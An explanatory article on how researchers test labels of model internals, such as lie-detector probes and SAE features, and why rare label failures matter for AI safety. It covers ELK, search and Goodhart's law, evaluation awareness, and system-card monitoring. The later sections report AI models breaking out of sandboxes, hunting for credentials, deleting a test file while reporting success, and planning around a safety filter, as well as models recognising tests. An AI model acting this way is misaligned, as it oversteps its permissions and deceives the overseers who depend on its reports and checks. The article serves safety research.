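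Training can also make a model say false things without a prompt telling it to lie. Cooney, at the UK AI Security Institute, points out that such a model may not be lying. If researchers train it to say that the sky is green, it may come to represent the sky as green, or it may just learn to produce the sentence. Cooney's team therefore trained 13 models to mention their hidden beliefs in the reasoning they write before answering. One kind treats the user as a woman, choosing feminine word endings when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

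On ordinary prompted lies, the Apollo probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85, and the "Did you lie?" probe had 0.81. On the specially trained models, these fell to 0.52 and 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. Cooney then used a prompt to give the original models the same hidden beliefs about gender. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, but the Apollo probe stayed near chance. The Apollo probe therefore seems unable to detect this kind of lie, while the "Did you lie?" probe loses much of its accuracy when the lie comes from training. None of the three confounder sets tests for a difference between prompted and trained lies.

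Part of the fall comes from the cut-offs. Both probes still had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so their rankings contained more information than their yes-or-no classifications. A cut-off can also make a probe look better than it is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that their probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers while flagging 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Cooney's replication revealed a discrepancy in the code that set the cut-off, and the corrected figure was 73.2 per cent.

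A detector that reads the model's reasoning text did best on the trained models, at 0.82, partly because the team had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. If a model's reasoning also hid its beliefs, testing detectors on it would be much harder, because researchers would have no independent way to label its lies.

Narrow training data explain many of the failures. When researchers know about a confounder and have examples in which it doesn't match the truth, they can usually train a probe that accounts for it, so the activations do contain useful information. But all these fixes addressed a flaw that someone had already noticed, and most needed labelled lies. The people who most need a detector are monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying, so they have plenty of honest conversations, where the correct answer and the model's output agree, and few or no examples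 where the two differ.

How much this matters depends on what people want from the detector. Cooney describes a *weak hope* that a lie detector may be useful as one of several auditing tools, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. The *strong hope* is that a detector could support claims such as "this model does not believe it has this goal" with at least 95 per cent confidence. Current probes might fulfil the weak hope, since even the two that did badly on the trained models ranked lies above honest answers more often than not. Cooney thinks current methods are far from fulfilling the strong hope.

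## How can a label be tested beyond its original examples?

Researchers found the lie detectors' flaws only when they built inputs on which the usual signs of truth didn't match the truth. The same approach works for any label. Researchers can create or find such inputs in several ways, but some methods can reveal only where a concept fails to activate when its label applies, or only where it activates when the label doesn't apply.

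### New data and written examples

Held-out text is the weakest test. It can reveal both kinds of error, but only if they are common in that text. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron labelled "the years 2000 and 2001" that is active only on "2000". OpenAI's simulation score used ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the five random excerpts have about a 0.5 per cent chance of including it, so the wrong label would almost certainly get a perfect score. If researchers instead write test sentences to fit the label, half of them will contain "2001" and reveal the error.

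In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested the labels of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons on new text. All the labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. To find cases where a neuron fired on text outside its label, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether they fitted the label. On average, a neuron was active on 64 per cent of the fitting strings, and only 50 per cent of the strings that activated it fitted. Among these labels, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with a combined measure of the two error rates, so it did not help identify the better ones. These were single neurons in an old model, so the figures may not apply to SAE features.

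A label that fits a dataset perfectly may still be wrong on other inputs, because the feature can also be active in the large regions without data that Zhang and colleagues describe.

### Minimal pairs and hard negatives

A *minimal pair* is two texts that differ only in the labelled property. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to find the best feature for a given concept in an SAE with about 131,000 entries, trained on Gemma 2 9B. For the concept of Portuguese text, one agent compared a Portuguese sentence about buying fruit with its translations. A feature it tested had a value of 26.33 on the Portuguese sentence, 1.80 on the Spanish and 0 on the English.

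The meaning was the same in all three, so the feature wasn't responding to fruit or shopping. But translation also changes the spelling, so a feature for letters such as "ã" could pass this test. A minimal pair can't separate the labelled property from anything else that always changes with it.

Researchers can also keep the labelled property and change something else in the input, to find cases where the label applies but the feature is inactive. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, studied a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3 4B labelled "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The feature was active on "can't" but had a value of zero on "won't" and "don't".

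*Hard negatives* are texts that don't fit the label but resemble texts that do. They can reveal when a feature activates on texts outside its label, but not when it fails to activate on texts the label covers. When an agent built on Claude Opus 5 was looking for a feature for cats, one candidate had a value of 32.92 on sentences about real cats, but also 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter". It was detecting the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it. Han and colleagues tested a feature for locks in computer code, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. The feature did not activate on a sentence about someone turning the lock on a door, which ruled out "the word *lock*" as a label.

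A single hard negative rules out one rival explanation. If researchers suspect a particular confounder, they can build a whole dataset of cases where either the concept or the confounder is present without the other, like the sets that separated truth from obedience in the lie-detector tests. This can reveal both kinds of error and show how often they occur in such cases, but only for a confounder researchers have already identified.

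### Searching for a disagreement

Researchers can also use an algorithm to search for errors. To find texts that activate the feature without fitting the label, it starts with a text that doesn't fit, tries replacing one token at a time, and keeps the replacements that most increase the activation. To find texts that fit the label without activating the feature, it starts with a text that fits and keeps the replacements that most reduce the activation. Adversarial attacks on image classifiers work similarly and can find patterns that people would be unlikely to test.

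Replacing a single word can change a text's correct label, unlike the invisible changes in adversarial images, so someone has to check whether the label still fits the altered text. The altered text may also be gibberish that no ordinary user would write, though an attacker might.

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token text has about a million possible single-token replacements, but about 475 billion ways to replace two tokens at once. An algorithm that changes one token at a time can miss two changes that only work together.

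### Changing the feature

All these tests observe when a feature is active. An *intervention* changes the feature and records what the model does, which can show whether the model uses it. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Researchers run the model on the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023, copy the value of a neuron labelled "years", and put that value into the run on 2023. If the neuron represents the year, the model should now answer 2001.

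Researchers tested whether groups of GPT-2 XL neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times or places affected the model's answers on tasks such as changing a verb's tense or naming a capital city. On most tasks, changing neurons chosen by their labels altered the answers about as often as changing random neurons. Neurons labeled for numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen for being active on the relevant words. They found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the answer. The model apparently spreads such information over hundreds of neurons, so a label can correctly describe a neuron's activity and still be a poor guide to its effect.

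*Steering* adds a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. Tan and colleagues steered Gemma with each feature and had GPT-4o rate how strongly the text expressed the concept. They compared the features chosen by agents with reference features chosen by people. On a scale from 0 to 100, the reference features scored 98.92 for separating texts that express the concept from other texts, but only 57.75 for steering. The best agent scores on these two measures were 92.91 and 31.47. A feature that detects a concept well may therefore be poor at steering the model toward it.

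### When an intervention misleads

An intervention can also produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) studied *activation patching* along a direction, in which researchers run a model on two inputs, then shift one input's activations along the direction until their score matches the other input's. If the model then answers as it would for the other input, the direction seems to carry the information that distinguishes the two.

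In their toy network, an input x produces three hidden values, x, 0 and x. The output is

0 × (first value) + 2 × (second value) + 1 × (third value) = x

Only the third value determines the network's output. The first value is *disconnected*, meaning that changing it has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

Suppose researchers patch from the input 5 into the input 1, along the direction that weights the first two hidden values equally. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) for input 5 and (1, 0, 1) for input 1. Matching their scores along this direction adds 2 to each of the first two values for input 1, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same output as input 5, although the network normally uses neither of the first two values. The patch works because the direction combines the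 first value, which varies between the inputs, with the second, which can change the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. They searched one part of the eighth layer for a direction that carried the order of the two names. Patching along it changed the predicted name in 4.2 per cent of cases, but in only 0.2 per cent after they removed its disconnected part. Patching along a direction in the activations that pass from layer to layer changed the name in 74.8 per cent of cases, and in 63.1 per cent after a similar removal. They concluded that patching along a direction can succeed without showing how the model normally works, and that this illusion is probably common.

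Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Geiger is also an author of the 2023 paper. They argue that inputs naturally vary along directions that later parts of a network ignore, so a good description of a network's representations will often include disconnected parts. They also regard the 4.2 per cent result as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6 per cent of the time and similar searches in another model have succeeded about 85 per cent of the time.

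Wu and colleagues mainly object that the test for an illusion can reject a good direction. In the toy network, patching the third value alone gives the right output, 5. But part of that value's direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. After removing that part, patching gives only 1.8. The misleading direction gives 2.6 after the same removal, so the test makes it look better than the value the network actually uses. Wu and colleagues say that the original code also rescales the remaining part to length 1. With that rescaling, both directions give 5, so the test still doesn't distinguish them in such a small network.

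No input to the toy network can produce the hidden values (3, 2, 1). The patch shows what the network would do in that state, but a label usually describes what happens on real inputs. Researchers who patch a feature should therefore check that the patched activations resemble those that real texts produce. In a large model, a direction may be inactive only because nobody has tried the text that would activate it. In that case, researchers can use the patch to work out what kind of unusual input to look for.

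### Agents that test rival descriptions

Researchers have begun to use AI agents to write and run tests, choosing each experiment based on earlier results. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that keeps several rival descriptions of a feature. For each description, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It then reads the activations, ranks the descriptions on seven measures and revises the weak ones. One feature's original label was about understanding technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responded to informal French.

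A revised description ranked first for 83 per cent of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64 per cent with GPT-4o mini. But each original competed with up to four revisions. With four, a revision would rank first 80 per cent of the time if all five descriptions were equally good. These rates therefore don't show that a typical revision is better than the original, and GPT-4o mini's revisions seem to have been worse on average.

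Han and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing one final description from each method. Their GPT-5 agent starts with four descriptions of a feature, then tests each one and accepts, rejects or revises it. They measured how reliably new texts written from a description activated the feature. The agent's descriptions scored higher than Neuronpedia-style ones at all 12 layers tested, across three models, though the test used only ten features per layer. At one layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the agent's descriptions scored 0.67 and the Neuronpedia-style ones 0.12, but at a layer of Qwen3 4B the scores were 0.23 and 0.12.

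Agents can also design a good test and then misread the result. The Claude Opus 5 agent that rejected the "cat" feature chose a feature for Portuguese even though its value was higher on the English translation (4.50) than on the agent's own Portuguese sentence (3.81). An agent built on GLM-5.2 chose a feature for descriptions of symptoms that had a value of 70.25 on a medical history without any symptoms, and dismissed this as negligible in its report.

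Agents are hard to judge by whether they reproduce published findings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the parts of small networks that researchers had already analysed in six studies. The agent ran an average of 14 experiments per part, but matched the published explanations only about as well as the same model did when given a fixed set of results in a single request.

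They found several problems with the comparison:

- *The published label may be wrong.* Researchers had described one part as attending to the previous token. In 150 texts from a general collection, it attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time.
- *The model may remember the answer.* Without running any experiments, Claude could list the parts involved in the Mary-and-John task and what each one did. Memory wasn't the whole explanation, because the agent did much worse when more than 70 per cent of its experimental data was noise.
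- *The score ignores the method.* An agent that tests its ideas on new sentences gets no more credit than one that guesses the same answer.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human label. If two parts of a model do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. Groups of parts that experts had identified scored much better on this test than random groups. The test can show that two parts are interchangeable, but not what either of them does.

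### Testing "harmful request" step by step

Suppose researchers want to test the invented feature labelled "harmful request". They first write rival descriptions that are precise enough to be wrong. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30 per cent of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to", which makes it hard to say what they predict. The researchers choose three rivals:

- *Harmful request:* the user asks for help in hurting someone.
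- *Violent vocabulary:* the text contains words for attacking, wounding or killing.
- *Harmful substances:* the text is about substances that can hurt people, whatever the purpose.

The researchers then write twenty pairs of texts, five of each kind in the table, so that the descriptions predict different results. They keep the texts in each pair similar in length and phrasing, and choose the cut-off before looking at any activations. The results are invented.

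| First text / second text | "Harmful request" predicts | "Violent vocabulary" predicts | "Harmful substances" predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which medicines would go unnoticed in a relative's tea / which medicines react badly with tea | Active on first | Silent on both | Active on both | Silent on both in 5 pairs |
| A battle's dead and wounded / the treaty that followed | Silent on both | Active on first | Silent on both | Active on first in 4 pairs, silent on both in 1 |
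| Beating up a neighbour / frightening a neighbour into moving out | Active on both | Active on first | Silent on both | Active on first in 5 pairs |
| How museums store arsenic / how museums store coins | Silent on both | Silent on both | Active on first | Silent on both in 5 pairs |

The label "violent vocabulary" predicts the result for 19 pairs, "harmful request" for 6 and "harmful substances" for 1. "Violent vocabulary" fails only on a review saying that a comedian "killed" on stage, where the feature did not activate.

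The researchers revise the leading description to "literal words for violence" and add a new rival, "words for bodily harm, whatever the cause". They need new pairs because they revised the label to fit the old ones. In one new pair, a man is bleeding after a fight in the first text and after a skiing accident in the second. If the feature is active on both, "bodily harm" is the better label. They repeat the process until they no longer have to change the description to fit new pairs.

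Researchers can also set the feature to zero while the chatbot responds to harmful requests. If the chatbot then refuses fewer of the requests that mention bodily harm, it probably uses the feature when deciding whether to refuse, and the label should mention this.

The pairs help the researchers choose a description, but an error rate requires random samples. The researchers draw these from the messages they care about and report a *domain of validity*, the kinds of input for which they have evidence. It might read as follows:

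- *Label:* words for bodily harm, whatever the cause.
- *Tested on:* English customer messages of up to 300 words, with a cut-off of 2.
- *False firing:* none in 100 random messages that activated the feature, so at most about 3 per cent of activations on such messages.
- *False silence:* 12 of 100 random messages that fitted the label.
- *Not tested:* other languages, computer code and long documents.

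### Exceptions that nobody looks for

To measure how much a tester misses, researchers need a feature whose true behaviour they know. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 functions built for this purpose. Some have hidden exceptions, where they behave differently on part of their domain. For example, one function returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. The tester chooses inputs, sees the outputs and writes a description of the function.

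The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. It often found the general rule but missed a small exception. Some numerical functions depart from their general rule on an interval as narrow as 5 within a range of 256, and there is a 37 per cent chance that 50 random test numbers will all miss such an interval. The scoring was also lenient about exceptions, because only two of the ten test questions for a function like the one for capitals came from the hidden part. A description that left that part out could still get eight right.

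Agents also tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds only to spiders or to the *New York Times*. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave the GPT-4 agent a few relevant examples to start from, its success rate on functions that detect a concept rose from 56 to 89 per cent, so much of the difficulty was in finding the right inputs to try.

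Newer agents have the same problem. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, three agents submitted features for Portuguese that did not activate on an ordinary Portuguese sentence about rain but did activate on an English warranty statement. The agents' own tests had not led them to reject those features.

People can't write a test for an exception they haven't thought of, and a search algorithm can only find texts it can reach from its starting point. With *FIND*, Schwettmann and colleagues could look up the exceptions that the agents had missed, but nobody has a list of exceptions for a real feature.

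## Why do rare disagreements matter for AI safety?

An undiscovered exception in a feature for Portuguese does little damage. It could do much more if people relied on the feature to judge the goals of a powerful AI system. The argument for worrying about this has five steps:

1. People learn about a system's goals partly by translating its internal concepts into words such as "safe" or "permitted".
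2. The system's behaviour depends on the internal concepts, and the words have no effect on it.
3. A concept and its translation can agree on every case people have checked and still differ on others.
4. The situations in which a mistake would do the most harm are among the hardest to check in advance.
5. A system that compares many possible plans can come across cases of disagreement even if they are very rare.

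Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's servers. Researchers find a feature that is active whenever the agent considers an action that the owner allows, and they label it "permitted". The feature actually responds to whether anything would block the action. The tests didn't reveal the difference because the company's access controls blocked exactly the actions that the owner didn't allow. Later the agent needs disk space and finds an old account that can delete another team's backups. Nothing blocks the deletion, so the feature is active and the agent goes ahead. Anyone who trusted the label would have expected the agent to stop, because the owner doesn't allow the deletion.

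Testers can't put a system in charge of a real power grid to see what it does, and they can't observe how it behaves when unobserved. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), lists gaps in supervision, unfamiliar conditions and pressure from the environment among the circumstances that can trigger deception after deployment. Test data are likely to be scarcest in these circumstances.

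### Search makes rarity no protection

Suppose 1 plan in 10,000, like deleting the backups, scores very well on the system's own concept but is a disaster for the owner. If the system compares n plans, the probability that at least one is of this kind is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

In an invented example, ordinary plans have values to the owner spread evenly between 0 and 10, and each one's score equals its value. The disastrous plans score 20 but are worth −100. The system always carries out the plan with the highest score.

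| Plans compared | Chance of meeting a disastrous plan | Average value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | −0.5 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −59.5 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | −100.0 |

Although the concept is the same in every row, a little search nearly doubles the value of the result and a lot of search ruins it.

The calculation assumes that the plans are independent random draws, but a real search usually varies the plans it already has. Such a search might never find a disastrous plan, or it might find one much sooner than random sampling would. Another assumption is that the disastrous plans outscore the ordinary ones. If their scores were spread from 0 to 10 like the rest, the chosen plan would be disastrous only 1 time in 10,000, however many plans the system compared. The calculation also assumes that nobody reviews the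 chosen plan before the system acts on it.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, strengthens whatever scored best over a huge number of attempts. The training process therefore does the searching, even though today's language models don't usually list 100,000 plans and rank them. An attacker who tries thousands of wordings on a chatbot is also searching for one that works.

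The table illustrates *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. People often summarize the law as saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here the score is exactly right for 9,999 in 10,000 randomly chosen plans, but it is a bad measure of the plan that wins a large search, because the search selects plans by their score.

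Developers can create the same problem by making a label their target. If they trained a model to keep a "deception" feature inactive, the training would reward honesty and any deception the feature misses equally. Anthropic monitored labelled features while training Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, and reports that it sometimes fixed problems the monitoring revealed but never used the features' activations as a direct training signal. This reduces the pressure toward behaviour the features miss but doesn't remove it, because developers who keep changing the training until an alarm stops are also searching, though slowly, for a model that doesn't trigger it.

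### When people can't check the answer

A person who reviewed every chosen plan could catch the deletion of the backups. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where review fails. An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the *predictor*, predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then searches for a sequence whose predicted video people would rate highly. Some sequences might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect.

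The predictor has to account for tampering to predict the video correctly, so its activations should contain information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a *reporter*, an extra part that reads the activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply the right answers only for situations they understand, so the training cases are simple and include some clumsy tampering.

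Two reporters would do equally well on these cases. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human concepts. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, for example, the translator checks whether the diamond's position is inside the vault or a robber's bag. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

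| Situation | Person's answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond sits on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A perfect fake replaces it | Yes | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, where the person's answer is wrong, so adding that answer to the training data would penalise the direct translator. This problem is worse than those with negated statements or obedient lies, where researchers knew the right answers and only had to collect the right examples. A system that relies on the human simulator in its search will also favour any tampering good enough to fool people.

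For a truth probe, the equivalent labels are "true" and "what a person would believe". Bao and colleagues suspect that their probes detect an overlap between the two.

More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat extra sensors, and they think it unwise for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. They examine various kinds of richer training data and ways of favouring honest reporters, and argue that none of them solves the problem.

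A later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could get around this by using the internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations a person would think possible. Its answers would then vary without being any more honest.

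These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can think of one plausible situation in which it fails, but they don't claim that real training would produce the human simulator. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and that translating directly may be the most natural way to answer. Someone who expects the direct translator to be simpler has less reason to worry. But if people make any mistakes in labelling the training cases, the human simulator gets a better training score because it copies them.

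Marks thinks interpretability has most to offer in situations like this, where no available data isolate the unwanted behaviour. He points to an experiment in which he and his colleagues removed a classifier's reliance on gender without labelled data that isolated gender, by deleting SAE features that people judged relevant. He accepts that the result is less impressive because deleting gendered words also worked well. The method also depends on people recognising the right features, so any errors in the labels affect it too. Another researcher doubted that the problem would arise in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

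### Models that recognise tests

Researchers call a model's recognition of tests *evaluation awareness*. If a model's activations reflect whether it is being tested, a feature that represents "avoid deceiving users" and one that represents "avoid deceiving users during a test" will agree on every test input.

To measure evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an earlier version of the model to describe individual activations in words. It applied this tool, the *activation verbalizer*, to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The model showed no sign of evaluation awareness in 83.0 per cent of its turns and some sign in 7.6 per cent, while 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In most of the turns that showed some sign, neither the model's written reasoning nor its answer mentioned a test. In one scenario, the model declined to help a customer of a fictional criminal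 marketplace buy enriched uranium. Its reasoning was only about nuclear weapons, but the verbalizer described a safety evaluation. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company, only seven showed signs of evaluation awareness.

To find out whether awareness of being tested changed the behaviour of an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a "test awareness" direction from matched prompts with and without the concept. It built similar directions for being monitored and for behaving differently when unobserved, then suppressed each one while the model ran. Bad behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model helped users with more harmful requests. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. Even with suppression, the model behaved better overall than two earlier Claude models did without it.

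Suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, and according to All Things How, Anthropic had not fully resolved the question before release.

Evaluation awareness kept rising through 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi finds it much higher in Google's new model, with conflicting evidence about how it affected the results.

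Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an enclosed computing environment. Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the tasks, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The drop could come from better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

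Logs from real use help somewhat because those situations are not tests, but the logs cover ordinary work much better than rare, high-stakes events. Anthropic notes that the verbalizer might wrongly indicate evaluation awareness more often in high-stakes settings than it did in the coding sessions.

### Labelled features in system cards

A *system card* is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Anthropic tried SAE features as a practical tool in its card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and for Mythos Preview it used them on a large scale. The procedure had four steps:

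1. Start from a list of concepts, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and use matched pairs of texts to find an SAE feature for each.
2. Regularly sample transcripts from training, and flag any in which a feature's highest activation is in the top 1 per cent of a reference set.
3. Have Claude sort the flagged transcripts into groups, and discard groups in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as a text about deception or a fictional character who deceives.
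4. Have people read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts.

A "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a computer for the files that would determine its grade. Another feature, labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", was active when the model emptied files because it had no tool for deleting them. The missing tool was a bug and emptying the files was a valid solution, but Anthropic worried that training on such episodes might teach the model to ignore restrictions.

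The third step deals with false firing but not false silence, because a transcript on which every feature is inactive never reaches the sorting stage. Anthropic found an example in which the model deleted a test file and then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10 per cent of tokens, but no SAE feature for graders was active. Anthropic suspects the dictionary was too small to have learned one. It trusts the verbalizer here because the descriptions were so consistent, but warns that the tool can make up details. It also didn't test whether the supposed reasoning about a grader affected the model's actions.

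A feature's label also may not indicate whether strengthening the feature will increase bad behaviour or make the model refuse. In one session, a model searched a computer's memory for credentials that nobody had given it while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Anthropic changed the feature's strength and let the model continue from the same point. Suppressing the feature made the model do the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model stopped and refused. In some other situations, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour and only stronger steering led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and its wrongness.

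In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way round it. Features for policy violations and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer described the model as treating its plan as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting round a check, not a judgement that doing so was wrong.

In the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic takes active features for concealment and manipulation as a sign that early versions "were aware their actions were deceptive". The card for Claude Mythos 5 similarly concludes from interpretability results that the model is aware when its actions break the rules. These conclusions depend on the labels staying accurate in long coding sessions, and on "concealment" meaning that the model is concealing something, not just that the situation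 involves concealment. Anthropic checked some of the features by steering, which is better evidence than the labels alone, but it also found that the effects of individual features often changed as training continued.

An evaluation-awareness probe had a similar weakness. Anthropic built the probe from prompts that did or didn't describe the situation as a test, and found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer. Anthropic put more trust in transcripts that both methods flagged.

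### Objections

Some people would argue that rare disagreements are a distraction because most harm comes from common inputs. The destructive acts Anthropic studied in Mythos Preview, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep or altering a live database when the user had only asked a question about it, happened during everyday programming. Improving a detector on ordinary messages helps users now, and working on rare cases takes time away from that.

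This objection gets weaker as the worst case gets worse. Suppose a service makes a mistake costing £1 in 1 conversation in 100, and a disastrous mistake in 1 conversation in 100 million. The small mistakes add a penny to the average cost of a conversation. If the disaster costs £100,000, it adds a tenth of a penny, but if it costs £10 billion, it adds £100. The objection is probably right for a chatbot that answers questions about recipes, but it is weaker for systems that control money, infrastructure or other AI systems. Developers can also find common failures in logs and fix them, and Anthropic believes it greatly reduced the destructive acts before release.

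Some probes do well on unfamiliar inputs. DeepMind's harmful-intent probe scored almost perfectly on new collections of prompts, which is fair evidence against a general claim that probes fail on such inputs. But people could label all those prompts, so the result doesn't show how well probes work where human judgement fails. A probe that ranks inputs almost perfectly can also make a few errors that a search could find.

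Nobody proposes to rely on labels alone. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic also uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testers. Marks argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. Combining safeguards can make failures much rarer. If 1 plan in 10,000 wrongly gets past the label and a second, independent check misses 1 in 10,000 of those, only 1 plan in 100 million gets past both. A search over 100,000 plans would then have about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding such a plan.

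It matters a great deal that the checks are independent. If a tenth of the plans that get past the label also get past the second check, the search finds a plan that gets past both 63 per cent of the time. Checks that all depend on what people can see share the blind spot in the diamond example. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later Anthropic model's safety assessment, raises the related concern that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

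A concept that nearly matches its label may fail only slightly. A simple proof supports this view when a plan's score never differs from its true value by more than δ. The plan with the highest score is then worth at most 2δ less than the best plan available, because its score can be too high by δ and the best plan's score too low by δ. With δ = 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 10, the system loses at most one point, however many plans it compares.

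In the table of disastrous plans, the concept was right far more often than this one needs to be, but it was off by 120 points in the rare cases when it was wrong. A search is therefore safe if the largest error is small, which a low error rate doesn't ensure. Random tests estimate how often a concept and its label disagree, but they give almost no information about how large the worst disagreement is.

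Limiting the search is another way to keep failures mild. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is disastrous. If the system picked at random from the best-scoring 1 per cent of plans instead of taking the best one, it would choose a disastrous plan at most 1 per cent of the time. That is still up to a hundred times more often than if it picked at random from all plans, and developers who want the most capable system have a reason to search harder.
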